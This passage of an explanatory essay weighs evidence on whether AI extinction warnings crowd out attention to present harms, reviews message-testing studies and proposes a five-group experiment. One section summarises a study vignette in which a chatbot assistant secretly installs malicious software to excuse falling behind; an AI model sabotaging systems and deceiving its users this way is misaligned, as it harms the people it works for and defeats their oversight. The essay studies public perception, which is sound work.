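Those figures come from an online analysis published a few months after the extinction warnings of spring 2023. Its author worked in AI governance and felt closer to people who focus on existential risk than to those who focus on current harms. The analysis used five indicators:

- **Policy.** President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. The author counted the UK summit as weak evidence on the other side.
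- **Google searches.** Interest in most current harms, and in the people and organisations working on them, held steady or rose after the warnings.
- **Followers on Twitter.** Prominent critics such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker gained followers faster during and after the surge in coverage.
- **Grants.** In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant had been $0.57 million over five.
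- **Environmentalism.** The author looked for signs that climate change had distracted people from problems such as air pollution, and found the comparison inconclusive.

The most careful analysis used a statistical model of the search data to estimate how interest in each of 14 topics changed as interest in existential risk rose, after allowing for general interest in AI. For ten topics, the estimate was indistinguishable from zero. Interest rose in Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, and fell in "copyright" and "AI ethics". Copyright is a poor measure, since most searches for it have nothing to do with AI. The fall for "AI ethics" was small, but it is what the critics would expect. The author accepted that the model was probably wrong, because other events could have affected both kinds of search.

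Bender and Whittaker were well known for attacking the extinction warnings, so their follower counts may reflect interest in that argument rather than in wrongful arrests or biased software. Foundations often take months to decide on grants, so awards in August may reflect priorities from before the spring.

This evidence is dated, since the figures stop less than a year after the warnings of spring 2023 and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The figures make it unlikely that work on present harms collapsed as soon as extinction risk became news, but they can't rule out a slower loss of money or attention.

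### Newer evidence on news coverage

A more detailed study of AI news, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), compared articles with the research papers behind the MIT Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. The news put more emphasis on tangible social harms such as misinformation, which was the seventh most common category in the research papers. This makes it hard to argue that extinction has taken over the news. But the comparison does not show how much coverage present harms would have had without talk of extinction, and one of the most prominent categories, misuse by malicious actors, can include both everyday fraud and biological weapons.

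*The Many Morals of AI* (2026) finds that North American stories about AI emphasise caution more than innovation or collaboration. But a cautionary story may be about a deepfake or the end of humanity, so the finding is consistent with both sides' accounts.

A larger body of material might help test whether talk of catastrophe displaces attention to present harms. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts as part of a study covering 2018 to 2024. They studied how people make sense of AI, not whether one risk crowds out another. However, they describe earlier work by Gilardi and colleagues that separates news about existential risk from news about immediate risks to society, a distinction that a test of displacement would need.

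### California passes both kinds of law

In 2025 California passed one law on present harms and another on catastrophic risk. SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. SB 53 requires the largest developers of advanced AI to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Governor Newsom signed both, a year after vetoing an earlier bill on catastrophic risk.

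This disproves the crudest form of the distraction hypothesis, in which a legislature that takes up catastrophe cannot act on anything else. Either law could still have slowed the other. Nobody can observe how the session would have gone without SB 53. Legislators might have passed SB 243 sooner or made it stricter, or they might have taken up a bill on biased hiring that never got a hearing. Growing public alarm about AI could also have helped both bills enough to hide any competition between them. The failure of SB 243 would not have proved the critics right either, because it might have failed for reasons unrelated to SB 53.

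### How to tell displacement from joint growth

A better test would follow many newspapers, funders or legislatures over several years and record how much work each did on present harms, on catastrophe and on both together. If attention to catastrophe displaces work on present harms, that work should grow more slowly, or shrink, at the institutions where interest in catastrophe rises most. If the two grow together, those institutions should do more work on both. Researchers would have to control for overall interest in AI, since a big product launch can increase coverage of both subjects.

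Researchers would also need to know what the attention or money would otherwise have gone to. If a newspaper cuts gadget reviews to cover extinction, its coverage of present harms doesn't shrink. Likewise, when a donor who cares only about extinction funds research on it, work on bias loses no money, because that donor would not have funded it anyway. Records of rejected grant applications would be more informative than a list of successful ones, and for legislatures the useful records are hearing times, amendments and bills that died in committee.

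Researchers could study the question more directly with an experiment in which legislative staff read a briefing on present harms, on catastrophe or on the connection between them, and then divide a fixed number of hours among AI bills. Staff who read the briefing on the connection might preserve time for present harms, or they might treat those harms as only a warning sign and spend the hours on catastrophe.

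## Which present harms move people more than extinction does

Warnings about extinction may leave concern about present harms mostly intact and still fail to make anyone act. A campaigner could instead open with a present harm and then bring in catastrophe, and two studies offer some guidance on which harm to choose. In a US survey, people found messages about jobs and children the most compelling. In a British trial, environmental damage made people most willing to act. Extinction came last in both. The studies compared harms separately and neither tested a linked message, so their results can suggest a good opening but can't show whether adding catastrophe would strengthen or weaken the message.

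### The US message test

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for responsible AI; Blue State, a campaign agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

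Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also scored very well, and those about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest average. The three messages about children scored more consistently than those on any other theme, which suggests the subject mattered more than the wording. In focus groups, people repeatedly mentioned Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two American teenagers whose suicides brought heavy news coverage of AI chatbots.

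Messages about weapons had middling results, but they did better than messages about extinction, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. An AI-assisted attack with such a weapon could kill a vast number of people, so people may be willing to listen to a warning about mass death if they recognise the danger. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about global security raised the scores, so these messages might do less well in a calmer year.

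The paper's abstract says that existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it ranked last or second-last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality, while those aged 35 to 44 paid more attention to mental health.

Three messages are a small sample of what a campaigner might say about a theme. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did badly enough to lower the whole theme's average, while the other two averaged zero. A different set of extinction messages might also have done better. Stories generally did worse in this test than plain statements of a risk, although a vivid story about one victim of an AI-designed nerve agent did best in a separate experiment.

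### How MaxDiff turns choices into scores

The researchers used *MaxDiff* (maximum difference scaling), a survey method in which people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling message from a small set. Each of the 1,063 people answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages at random. On average, each person saw each message about 3.3 times, and each message appeared about 3,540 times in total.

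The paper's text doesn't give a scoring formula, but the simplest one is:

Score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

The result runs from −1, when everyone who sees a message picks it as the least compelling, to +1, when everyone picks it as the most compelling. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Message | Shown | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
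|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is taking entry-level jobs | 3,540 | 1,240 | 532 | +0.20 |
| A message of average appeal | 3,540 | 885 | 885 | 0 |
| AI could end humanity | 3,540 | 530 | 1,415 | −0.25 |

When asked to rate each message from 1 to 10, many people give high ratings to everything. MaxDiff avoids this by making them choose, but its scores are only relative. Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so the scores must average about zero however good or bad the whole set is. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages still has to name a least compelling one 15 times. A low score for extinction therefore shows that people preferred the other messages, but the extinction messages may still have moved many people.

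The score also depends on which other messages were tested. If the researchers had replaced the three jobs messages with three dull ones about software standards, the extinction messages would have won more comparisons and scored higher, even though nobody had changed their mind about extinction.

For the same reason, researchers can't use the separate scores to predict how a linked message would do. In the invented example, a message combining job loss with extinction might score between the two, above both or below both. Researchers would have to test the combined message alongside the two separate ones to find out.

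### The British trial

In March 2026, the Social Change Lab ran a preregistered randomised trial with 3,467 British adults to measure how willing people were to act after reading about different AI harms. On the Lab's mobilisation index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harms to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

These figures come from an online essay about the trial, and a search did not find the Lab's own report. The essay doesn't explain how the Lab scaled the index, which makes the numbers hard to interpret. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the Lab set the strongest harm at 100 and scored the others relative to it. Extinction came last but scored 14, so zero probably doesn't represent the weakest harm. It may represent the answers of people who read about no harm.

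If that guess is right, reading about extinction did make people more willing to act, by about a seventh as much as reading about environmental harms. But we still couldn't tell how large either effect was, because large and small effects could both produce scores of 100 and 14. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of people would act without reading anything. If the environmental text raised this to 30%, the extinction text would raise it to about 21.4%, almost nine percentage points lower. If the environmental text raised it only to 21%, the extinction text would raise it to about 20.1%, less than one point lower.

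By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had also signed a petition for AI regulation. Signing is stronger evidence of mobilisation than saying what one might do, but the essay reports only one figure for all participants. It doesn't show whether people who read about data centres signed more often than people who read about extinction, or whether either group signed more often than people who read about neither. The Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, a website where projects seek donations, planned for eight groups. If the final trial had that many, each group would have had about 430 people, and the signing rates of two groups would have had to differ by roughly six percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

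Anger was reportedly the only emotion that predicted action. The Lab had expected something like this, since its 2025 essay for Waging Nonviolence put grievance, particularly anger, first among five ingredients of a successful movement. But the trial assigned people to texts rather than emotions, so it can't establish whether anger caused them to act. People who already distrusted technology companies may have been both angrier and more willing to sign, in which case making other readers angry might not produce more signatures.

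Both research teams wanted to help campaigners. The summary by Trippenbach and colleagues describes the work as reframing risk communication "for public mobilization", and the Lab told potential donors that AI safety campaigners could use its findings immediately. Both teams want action on AI safety, and Trippenbach and colleagues say that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so neither team has an obvious reason to make extinction look weak. But they judged messages by whether people would act on them, and neither ranking measures whether a message leaves people well informed. The Lab also has close ties to climate activism. Its founder worked with Extinction Rebellion, and the Climate Emergency Fund has given it money. Registering a trial in advance limits how researchers can analyse the answers, but it can't make up for an extinction text that is duller than the environmental one.

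As evidence of the same pattern outside the survey, the essay compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition against a proposed data centre in Pennsylvania, which collected more than 1,800 signatures. This comparison is weak because signing a petition takes a minute and a march takes most of a day. The people in Pennsylvania could also expect to stop a particular building, while the London protesters could not expect such a definite result.

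### Why jobs did better in one study than in the other

Jobs led the US ranking but scored only 58 in Britain, though the two results may conflict less than this suggests. In Britain, job loss still outscored both relationship harms and extinction, and of the four British scores in the essay, only the one for environmental harms was higher. The US research had no environmental theme to compare with jobs.

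American readers seem to respond to environmental arguments about AI. In a US online experiment, Brodeur and colleagues found that negative messages about AI's environmental impact increased support for regulation. If the US message test had included electricity bills and water use, jobs might well have come second. The British trial apparently had no separate theme for children, the runner-up in the US test, so that theme has no British score.

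A difference between the two countries could also matter. Trippenbach and colleagues think that inflation and living costs made job loss feel especially personal to Americans. But ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports a King's College London survey in which seven in ten people worried about AI's economic effects and 57% expected widespread unemployment. Worry is high in both countries, so if country explains the gap, it is probably because Americans and Britons differ in what they think they can do about job loss.

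The tasks also differed. In the US, people compared messages and picked one, which partly meant predicting their own reactions. In Britain, people read about a harm and then either said what they would do or had the chance to do it. A worker might pick the jobs message as the most compelling of four and still not sign anything. This is plausible because people in the US focus groups tended to see retraining as a personal responsibility. With a planned data centre, by contrast, people can be angry with the owner, and a council can refuse permission.

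Timing may have affected both rankings. People were using the chatbot Grok to make fake nude images, and in the week when news coverage of this peaked, British participants wrote more about child safety in their own words. A campaigner who relied on either ranking a year later could easily choose the wrong harm.

### Why extinction might do so badly

Trippenbach and colleagues offer four explanations, all drawn from research on other subjects: three barriers to engaging with extinction and one reason why some present harms move people. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for how terror management theory or the self-reference effect works with AI, and their test did not isolate the other two explanations.

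| Explanation | What earlier research found | Evidence about AI |
|---|---|---|
| People avoid thoughts of death (terror management theory) | Reminders of death make people defensive and more attached to their existing views | Inferred |
| People underestimate exponential growth | Even educated people who know about the bias guess too low when a quantity keeps doubling | Inferred |
| Extinction has no personal reference point (the self-reference effect) | People remember information better when they relate it to themselves | Inferred; the high scores for jobs and children fit |
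| Examples of present harms come easily to mind (the availability heuristic) | People judge an event more likely when they can easily think of examples | Inferred; data on Google searches fit |

Avoidance of death can't explain the US ranking by itself. The children's theme reminded people of teenagers who had killed themselves, and the theme of weapons of mass destruction also involves death, yet both did better than extinction. British polling also casts doubt on the idea that people simply ignore such warnings. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Britons cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that, after a run of warnings from AI researchers, almost one in four Britons told the polling firm Opinium they had stopped using AI or were using it less. People may misremember why they changed a habit, though, and using a chatbot less puts no pressure on a government.

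The argument from exponential growth applies best to forecasts of AI that rapidly improves itself, but a message can describe a loss of control without that acceleration. If exponential growth bias were the main obstacle, a slower scenario should work noticeably better. A researcher could test this by changing only the speed of events in the message.

A missing personal connection fits the ranking better, since most people have a job or a child, or know someone who does. But people without children still ranked the children's theme second, which looks more like concern for others than for themselves. The original effect is also about memory, while the US participants chose between messages in front of them. Their choices don't show which message they would remember a week later.

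The evidence on the availability of examples comes from Google search trends. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in April 2023, October 2024 and August 2025, each time after news of a death, and the last jump came with a rise in searches for "AI regulation". Search interest in regulation had stayed near zero through the UK's AI Safety Summit and the best-known public letters about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues call this evidence illustrative but limited. People search for what is in the news, so the trends may show only that the deaths received more coverage or that the coverage mentioned regulation more often.

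#### The problem of *The Day After*

These explanations don't easily account for *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite it as a film that raised public concern about an issue, although its subject was a threat to civilisation that had never happened.

They reply that people already had some experience of what nuclear war would be like. Nuclear weapons had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and schoolchildren learned what had happened there. Millions of people had also lived through the bombing of other cities in the Second World War. The campaigners who won the early nuclear treaties remembered that war themselves, so a film about a much larger one could build on something real, whereas nobody has comparable memories of an AI takeover.

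This distinction is reasonable, but it weakens the claim about personal experience. Americans under 38 in 1983 had been born after the war, and few older ones had seen a bombed city. Most viewers knew about such destruction from photographs, lessons and other people's stories. If second-hand knowledge is enough, then the lack of a convincing precedent for extinction by AI matters more than the lack of a personal connection, and a well-documented accident could provide that precedent. Trippenbach and colleagues think that films such as *The Terminator* can't provide one, because killer robots and heroes make the danger look like fiction.

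The reply may also explain the result for weapons of mass destruction in the US test, since those messages could also draw on dangers people already knew about. A campaigner could test this by comparing a message about AI helping someone make a known weapon with one about AI killing everyone by unspecified means.

### Who worries about what

The messages were developed from an earlier survey, which is the basis of Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). The survey, conducted in June 2025, covered about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Sixty per cent of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 52% worried about a child becoming friends with an AI and 69% about a child forming a romantic relationship with one.

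Concern was higher among women and people on lower incomes. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that many people see AI as one more part of a system that already works against them. In the focus groups, people talked about respect and being replaceable as well as wages. This could affect how a linked message describes job loss, because a worker who feels disposable may take little interest in national unemployment figures.

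The researchers also looked for groups that campaigners could mobilise. They asked people to place themselves between 15 pairs of opposing statements, combined answers that tended to go together, and used a statistical model to sort everyone into 20 groups. They then picked out five groups that combined worry about AI, or a job exposed to it, with a readiness to take civic action. The paper describes two of them:

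- **Tech-Positive Urbanites**, an estimated 20.2 million people, use AI eagerly and fear for their own jobs. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything they do at work.
- **World Guardians**, an estimated 31.2 million, worry less about their own jobs and more about society. They are concerned about AI decisions in warfare (57%) and politics (54%), and 60% of them think there is too little regulation.

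The researchers chose these groups partly because they were ready to act, so their readiness is unsurprising. The paper reports the message test results by age, sex, parenthood and vote, but not for these groups. World Guardians seem a promising audience for a linked message because they already see AI as making other global problems worse, but this is a guess until someone tests such a message on them.

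These findings may not hold in other countries, or for long. In a follow-up in Sweden, Futurion (2026) found people more negative about AI and more worried about unemployment than in the original five countries. AI ranked low among public concerns in the 2025 survey, but that may have changed. GZERO Media (2026) reports a newer poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. The two surveys asked different questions in mostly different countries, so they don't prove that AI has become a higher priority, but campaigners should no longer assume that the public ranks it near the bottom.

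### Did concern about losing control really halve?

Sources disagree about whether concern about losing control of AI has fallen. The online essay that summarises the British trial says the Seismic survey found a drop from 67% to 36% in two years. If the fall is real, it would suggest that years of extinction warnings had failed or even backfired. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, say that concern was holding steady at around 60%, and they cite the same Seismic report among their sources.

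The June 2025 survey couldn't have measured a two-year change by itself, so the 67% must have come from an earlier poll. The comparison is meaningful only if both polls used the same question and sampled similar people. Other polls from 2025 show no sign of a collapse. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov survey in which 63% of US adults thought it likely that AI would advance beyond human control. That question was about likelihood, though, and people can think something is likely without worrying much about it.

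A change in how pollsters count the answers could produce a fall of this size. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports that 85% of US adults were concerned in summer 2025. Leaving out the 27% who were only "somewhat" concerned gives 58%, and counting only the "extremely" concerned gives 31%. If one poll reported the 58% and a later one the 31%, concern would appear to have almost halved, even if everyone had given the same answer both times. There is no evidence that this explains the fall from 67% to 36%, but campaigners shouldn't cite that fall as a trend without seeing the wording of both questions.

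## Does concern about a present harm carry over to catastrophic risk?

Campaigners who open with job losses or a chatbot's victims, because those subjects move people most, hope the concern will spread to catastrophic risk. *Carry-over* is a rise in concern about one risk caused by a message about a different risk. Psychologists have found carry-over among everyday dangers, and people readily judge all AI systems by the misconduct of one. But no published experiment seems to show that a story about a present-day AI harm makes people more concerned about an AI catastrophe. The experiments on how carry-over might happen used stories about one harm or failure at a time, so none tested a message linking a present harm to catastrophic risk.

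### A bad feeling that spreads

Johnson and Tversky ran the classic experiments in *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983). Participants read a short newspaper-style report of a tragic death, such as one from leukaemia, fire or murder, and then estimated how many people die from each of a range of causes. The reports raised estimates for many causes, and the increase was no larger for causes similar to the one in the report. Johnson and Tversky had expected reading about leukaemia, for instance, to affect estimates for other cancers more than estimates for accidents. A report of a happy event lowered estimates by a comparable amount.

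Their explanation was *affect*, the psychologists' term for good or bad feeling. A sad report made readers feel worse, and other dangers then seemed more common to them.

If bad feeling spreads, a report about leukaemia should also raise concern about fires and floods, and a story about a deepfake victim should raise concern about an AI catastrophe. The finite pool of worry hypothesis predicts the opposite, that the leukaemia report would draw worry away from fires and floods. Both ideas could be right over different periods, since Johnson and Tversky asked for estimates soon after the report, while a recession can draw worry away from other risks for years. Hoes and Gilardi's first study fits the idea that bad feeling spreads, because its extinction headlines also raised belief in immediate harms.

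Even if this effect occurs with AI, it may not help campaigners much. People who have become more nervous about everything have no particular reason to want an AI law, and the mood may pass by the next day. The effect also may not extend to an AI takeover, which has never killed anyone, because the participants estimated deaths from familiar causes.

Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, Anger, and Risk*, found that fearful people made pessimistic estimates of risk and angry people made optimistic ones. Stories that make people angry might therefore do little to persuade them that a catastrophe is likely, even if the anger leads them to sign a petition, as the British trial seems to suggest.

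### A case that is easy to picture

A detailed account of one person harmed by a chatbot might make other AI disasters easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely, through the availability heuristic.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports the most relevant experiment, which Tabi Ward led as her honours thesis. Her team recruited 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia through Prolific and gave each one a short story to read. The stories covered risks such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each risk had two stories, one about an individual victim and one that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. Participants reported their concern about AI risks before and after reading.

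Concern rose whichever story people read. The post mentions no group that read nothing, so part of this rise could come from answering the same questions twice. The comparison between versions is more reliable because the researchers assigned the stories at random. Concern was 0.06 points higher after the stories about individuals (p = 0.016). The post doesn't give the scale's length, but the sample size and p-value imply a difference of roughly 0.11 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). If the analysis adjusted for people's earlier answers, the true figure is smaller.

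Readers also rated the stories about individuals as more vivid. (One caption in the post has this the wrong way round.) The team then used a *mediation analysis* to estimate how much of the 0.06 vividness could account for:

| Part of the effect | Size | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Through vividness | 0.04 | Interval from 0.03 to 0.06 |
| Through how controllable the risk seemed | About zero | Interval includes zero |
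| Left over | 0.02 | p = 0.422 |

The team's conclusion that vividness fully explained the effect is too strong. The part that vividness left unexplained had a standard error of 0.03, and the data are also consistent with an unexplained part as large as the whole effect of 0.06. The researchers also randomised the kind of victim rather than vividness itself, so a more upsetting story might have raised ratings of both vividness and concern.

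None of this shows that concern carried over to catastrophic risk. The post describes the outcome only as "concern about AI risks" and doesn't give the questions. Someone who had just read about a deepfake victim could report more concern about AI risks while thinking only of deepfakes. The story about the nerve-agent victim comes closest to catastrophe, but if it only made readers more concerned about chemical weapons, their concern didn't carry over from one harm to another.

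One commenter on *if trying to communicate about ai risks make it vivid* doubted that the result applies to existential risk from advanced AI, saying that making those scenarios too specific seems to backfire. The commenter gave no data, but sceptics do have more details to reject when a scenario is specific.

Another experiment found no clear effect on concern, but it could easily have missed one twice the size of Ward's. *Study Report: What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes a survey of 403 people in the US in October 2025, who rated their concern about 16 AI issues. About half saw a one-sentence definition of each issue. The rest also saw a longer description with examples, such as scammers who clone a child's voice to demand money from a parent. The longer descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 on a scale of 0 to 4, which was not statistically significant, and Travis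 M. writes that the extra information made no difference. But with about 200 people in each group, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.28 standard deviations or larger.

### An inference from one system to the rest

A listener might instead reason that if developers can't control a chatbot, they won't be able to control a stronger system. This requires treating the two systems as the same kind of thing, which people seem very willing to do.

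Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 people on failures of AI in government. One real case they mention is an Arkansas system that cut disabled people's care hours without good reason. After learning that one AI system had failed, participants expected a different AI system to fail too. They generalised much less from one human official to another. Longoni and colleagues' explanation is that people see AI systems as an outside group, and people tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. When asked to rate how far various agents belonged to their own group, on a scale of 1 to 7, people gave humans an average of 5.34 and algorithms 1.86.

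Deliberate wrongdoing has a similar effect. In the first experiment in *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), some participants read about a chatbot assistant that installed malicious software on office computers to have an excuse for falling behind, while others read that it installed ordinary software to do its job. Participants then rated how likely chatbot assistants in general were to act immorally, on a scale of 1 to 7. The average was 3.93 among those who read about the sabotage and 2.74 among the others. Sabotage by a human assistant damaged the reputation of human assistants by a similar amount. In the second experiment, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated AIs or humans in general. They still judged AIs more harshly after reading about one AI's sabotage, but did not do the same for humans when the saboteur was a person.

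These ratings are somewhat relevant to loss of control, since participants rated how likely an AI was to do something illegal even if an authority figure told it not to. But neither research team asked about catastrophe, and a person can expect chatbots to break rules without expecting any AI to kill huge numbers of people.

This reasoning should also work better for some present harms than for others. Ezal acted alone, whereas a person makes a deepfake and an employer decides on layoffs. Readers of stories about deepfakes or layoffs may conclude that people are misusing AI, which is little evidence about whether AI can escape control. Jobs, the top theme in the US message test, may therefore be a poor example for a message about loss of control.

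#### When failure makes AI look harmless

A present failure can also make AI seem too weak to be dangerous. Two earlier studies found that people thought an AI less accurate when it made mistakes on easy tasks than on hard ones, according to *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026). According to an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), people read too much into an AI's failure at something humans find easy, though such a failure need not mean the AI performs poorly overall.

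People also expect an AI's different abilities to rise and fall together. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that they keep expecting this even after they see evidence against it. So a reader who learns that facial recognition software confused two men may conclude that AI couldn't design a pathogen, while one who hears a flawless fake of a politician's voice may conclude that it could. Campaigners who want listeners to infer danger are therefore probably better off citing a harm that AI causes by being good at something than an embarrassing mistake. The chatbot cases could have either effect, since a chatbot that talks a teenager into self-harm is both badly controlled and persuasive.

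### When the present harm replaces the larger one

People could also come to use "AI risk" to mean the present harm. A parent who has read about a suicide involving a chatbot may think of that case whenever AI risk comes up, and never consider catastrophe. This is more likely when the case is easy to remember, so a vivid case that might help concern carry over to catastrophic risk could also prevent it from doing so.

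Extinction comes to mind less often than nearer harms. In the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), students described their biggest concerns about the technology's future in their own words. Job loss came up in 44 answers and extinction in nine. Students also answered a separate question about whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the survey reports that many were worried about economic disruption or extinction. Some of them evidently took extinction seriously but wrote about jobs when they had to choose what to mention. These were students at one university, and the survey didn't test whether hearing about jobs had made them less likely to think of extinction.

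If concern about a present harm replaces concern about catastrophe, a general question about AI would not detect it. In a hypothetical example, a story about chatbots raises a person's concern about chatbots from 5 to 8 out of 10 and lowers their concern about catastrophe from 5 to 4. When asked about "AI risks", the person thinks of chatbots and gives a higher answer than before. A campaign that measured only that answer would wrongly conclude that the story had raised concern about catastrophe.

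Naming the catastrophe in a linked message and explaining why the chatbot matters to it might prevent this. It might also fail, because readers could remember only the teenager. Researchers could test this by asking readers a week later what the message was about.

### Why surveys can't settle it

People who worry about present harms also tend to worry about catastrophe. In the survey that Travis M. describes, people who were more concerned about any one of the 16 issues tended to be more concerned about each of the others. The average correlation was 0.48, where 1 is a perfect match, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in people's answers. Superintelligence, which the survey defined as AI that far surpasses humans and could shape civilisation in harmful ways, ranked 13th of the 16, but average concern about it was still above "somewhat concerned".

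This correlation could exist even if campaigns that raise concern about deepfakes have no effect on concern about superintelligence. Anxious people may worry more about everything, and people who distrust technology companies may worry more about everything those companies make. The correlation could also come from people who habitually pick the high end of a scale, since they will do so on all 16 questions.

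The correlation could persist even if a message raised concern about a present harm and lowered concern about catastrophic risk. Suppose Ana rates her concern about deepfakes at 8 and about superintelligence at 7, while Ben rates his at 3 and 2. Both then read a story that raises their first rating by one point and lowers their second by one point. Ana is still more concerned than Ben about both, so a survey would find the same strong correlation as before.

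Hoes and Gilardi found that answers about existential and immediate risks formed separate clusters, which seems to conflict with the single factor found in the 2025 survey. The results may differ because Hoes and Gilardi asked what AI could do, while the 2025 survey asked how concerned people were. A nervous temperament probably affects worry more than it affects beliefs about technology.

The 2025 survey might still allow a rough test of carry-over, because participants rated the 16 issues in random order. If concern carries over, people who rated superintelligence after deepfakes, scams and job losses should have rated it higher than people who rated it early. With 403 participants, the survey could detect only a fairly large difference, which might also reflect tiredness or comparison with the earlier issues.

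### The experiment that would answer the question

A non-exhaustive search found no randomised experiment that compared a linked message with the same content unlinked, though campaign groups may have unpublished tests. Trippenbach and colleagues kept present harms and extinction in separate texts, as did Hoes and Gilardi. Two other studies also come close. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read one of three warnings about powerful technology or a *WIRED* article about AI that avoided the subject. Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, assigned 635 Chinese adults to read about either visible or invisible AI risks, from one of six sources.

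In 2026 campaigners used dial tests, which measure how an audience reacts from moment to moment but can't replace a randomised comparison of this kind.

The experiment needs five groups. Using the chatbot message from earlier, they would read:

| Group | Chatbot case | Catastrophe | Sentence connecting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (neutral text about AI) | No | No | No |
| Present harm only | Yes | No | No |
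| Catastrophe only | No | Yes | No |
| Side by side | Yes | Yes | No |
| Linked | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Everyone would then rate their concern about an AI catastrophe, in a question that describes one. Three subtractions give the answers that matter:

- Carry-over = present harm only − control
- Effect of adding the chatbot case to a warning = side by side − catastrophe only
- Effect of the link = linked − side by side

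Suppose average concern, out of 100, is 50 in the control group, 51 for a message about the present harm, 56 for one about the catastrophe, 57 for one that presents both side by side and 59 for one that links them. The link adds two points compared with presenting both side by side. A researcher who had only the control group and the linked message would find a nine-point difference and might attribute all of it to the link, although most of it came from mentioning catastrophe.

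The side-by-side text should contain a neutral sentence about AI in place of the connecting one, so that both versions are the same length. Some readers of the side-by-side text will work out the connection for themselves, which would make the effect of stating it look smaller than it is, so the researchers should ask everyone who reads that version whether they saw a connection. They should also repeat the experiment with other harms and other kinds of connection, because a single text about chatbots can't show whether links work in general.

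Extra questions could help to show how any carry-over happened:

| If this is what happens | Concern about house fires | Concern about AI catastrophe | First thing "AI risk" brings to mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad feeling spreads | Rises | Rises | Could be anything |
| Disaster becomes easier to picture | Little change | Rises | Some kind of AI disaster |
| People infer that AI is hard to control | Little change | Rises, with less faith in developers' control | Loss of control |
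| The present harm replaces the larger one | Little change | Stays flat or falls | The chatbot case |

The question about what comes to mind would have to come before any question that names a risk.

#### How many people it would take

The effect of one sentence is likely to be small, so the experiment should be able to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. If answers on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2.5, that is a quarter of a point. The average would rise by that much if one person in eight moved up two points and nobody else changed.

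For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from requiring 80% *power*, which is an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large if it exists. With d = 0.1 and less rounding in the bracket, the formula gives 2 × 7.85 ÷ 0.01, or about 1,570 people per group and 7,850 in all five groups.

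Manoli and colleagues provide a check on this figure. They calculated that they needed 787 people in total to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two halves of their sample. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take four times as many, which is 3,148 people, or 1,574 in each half.

Such an experiment is large but feasible. Hoes and Gilardi's last study had about 1,200 people per group. Researchers could save money by putting 1,570 people in each of the linked and side-by-side groups and about 400 in each of the others, for a total of around 4,340. With the smaller groups, however, they could detect only differences of about 0.2 standard deviations or more, and carry-over from the present harm alone might be smaller than that.

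The researchers could also ask people about catastrophe beforehand. If the earlier and later answers correlated at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier ones would cut the required sample to about 800 people per group. The two surveys should be about a week apart, so that the first doesn't prompt people to think about catastrophe just before they read.

Testing whether a link persuades one audience and puts off another would take many more people. The researchers would need about 6,280 people in each of the two main groups to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the link's effects on two equal halves of the sample, such as people who trust AI companies and people who don't.

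## When the link is believed and when it looks like hype

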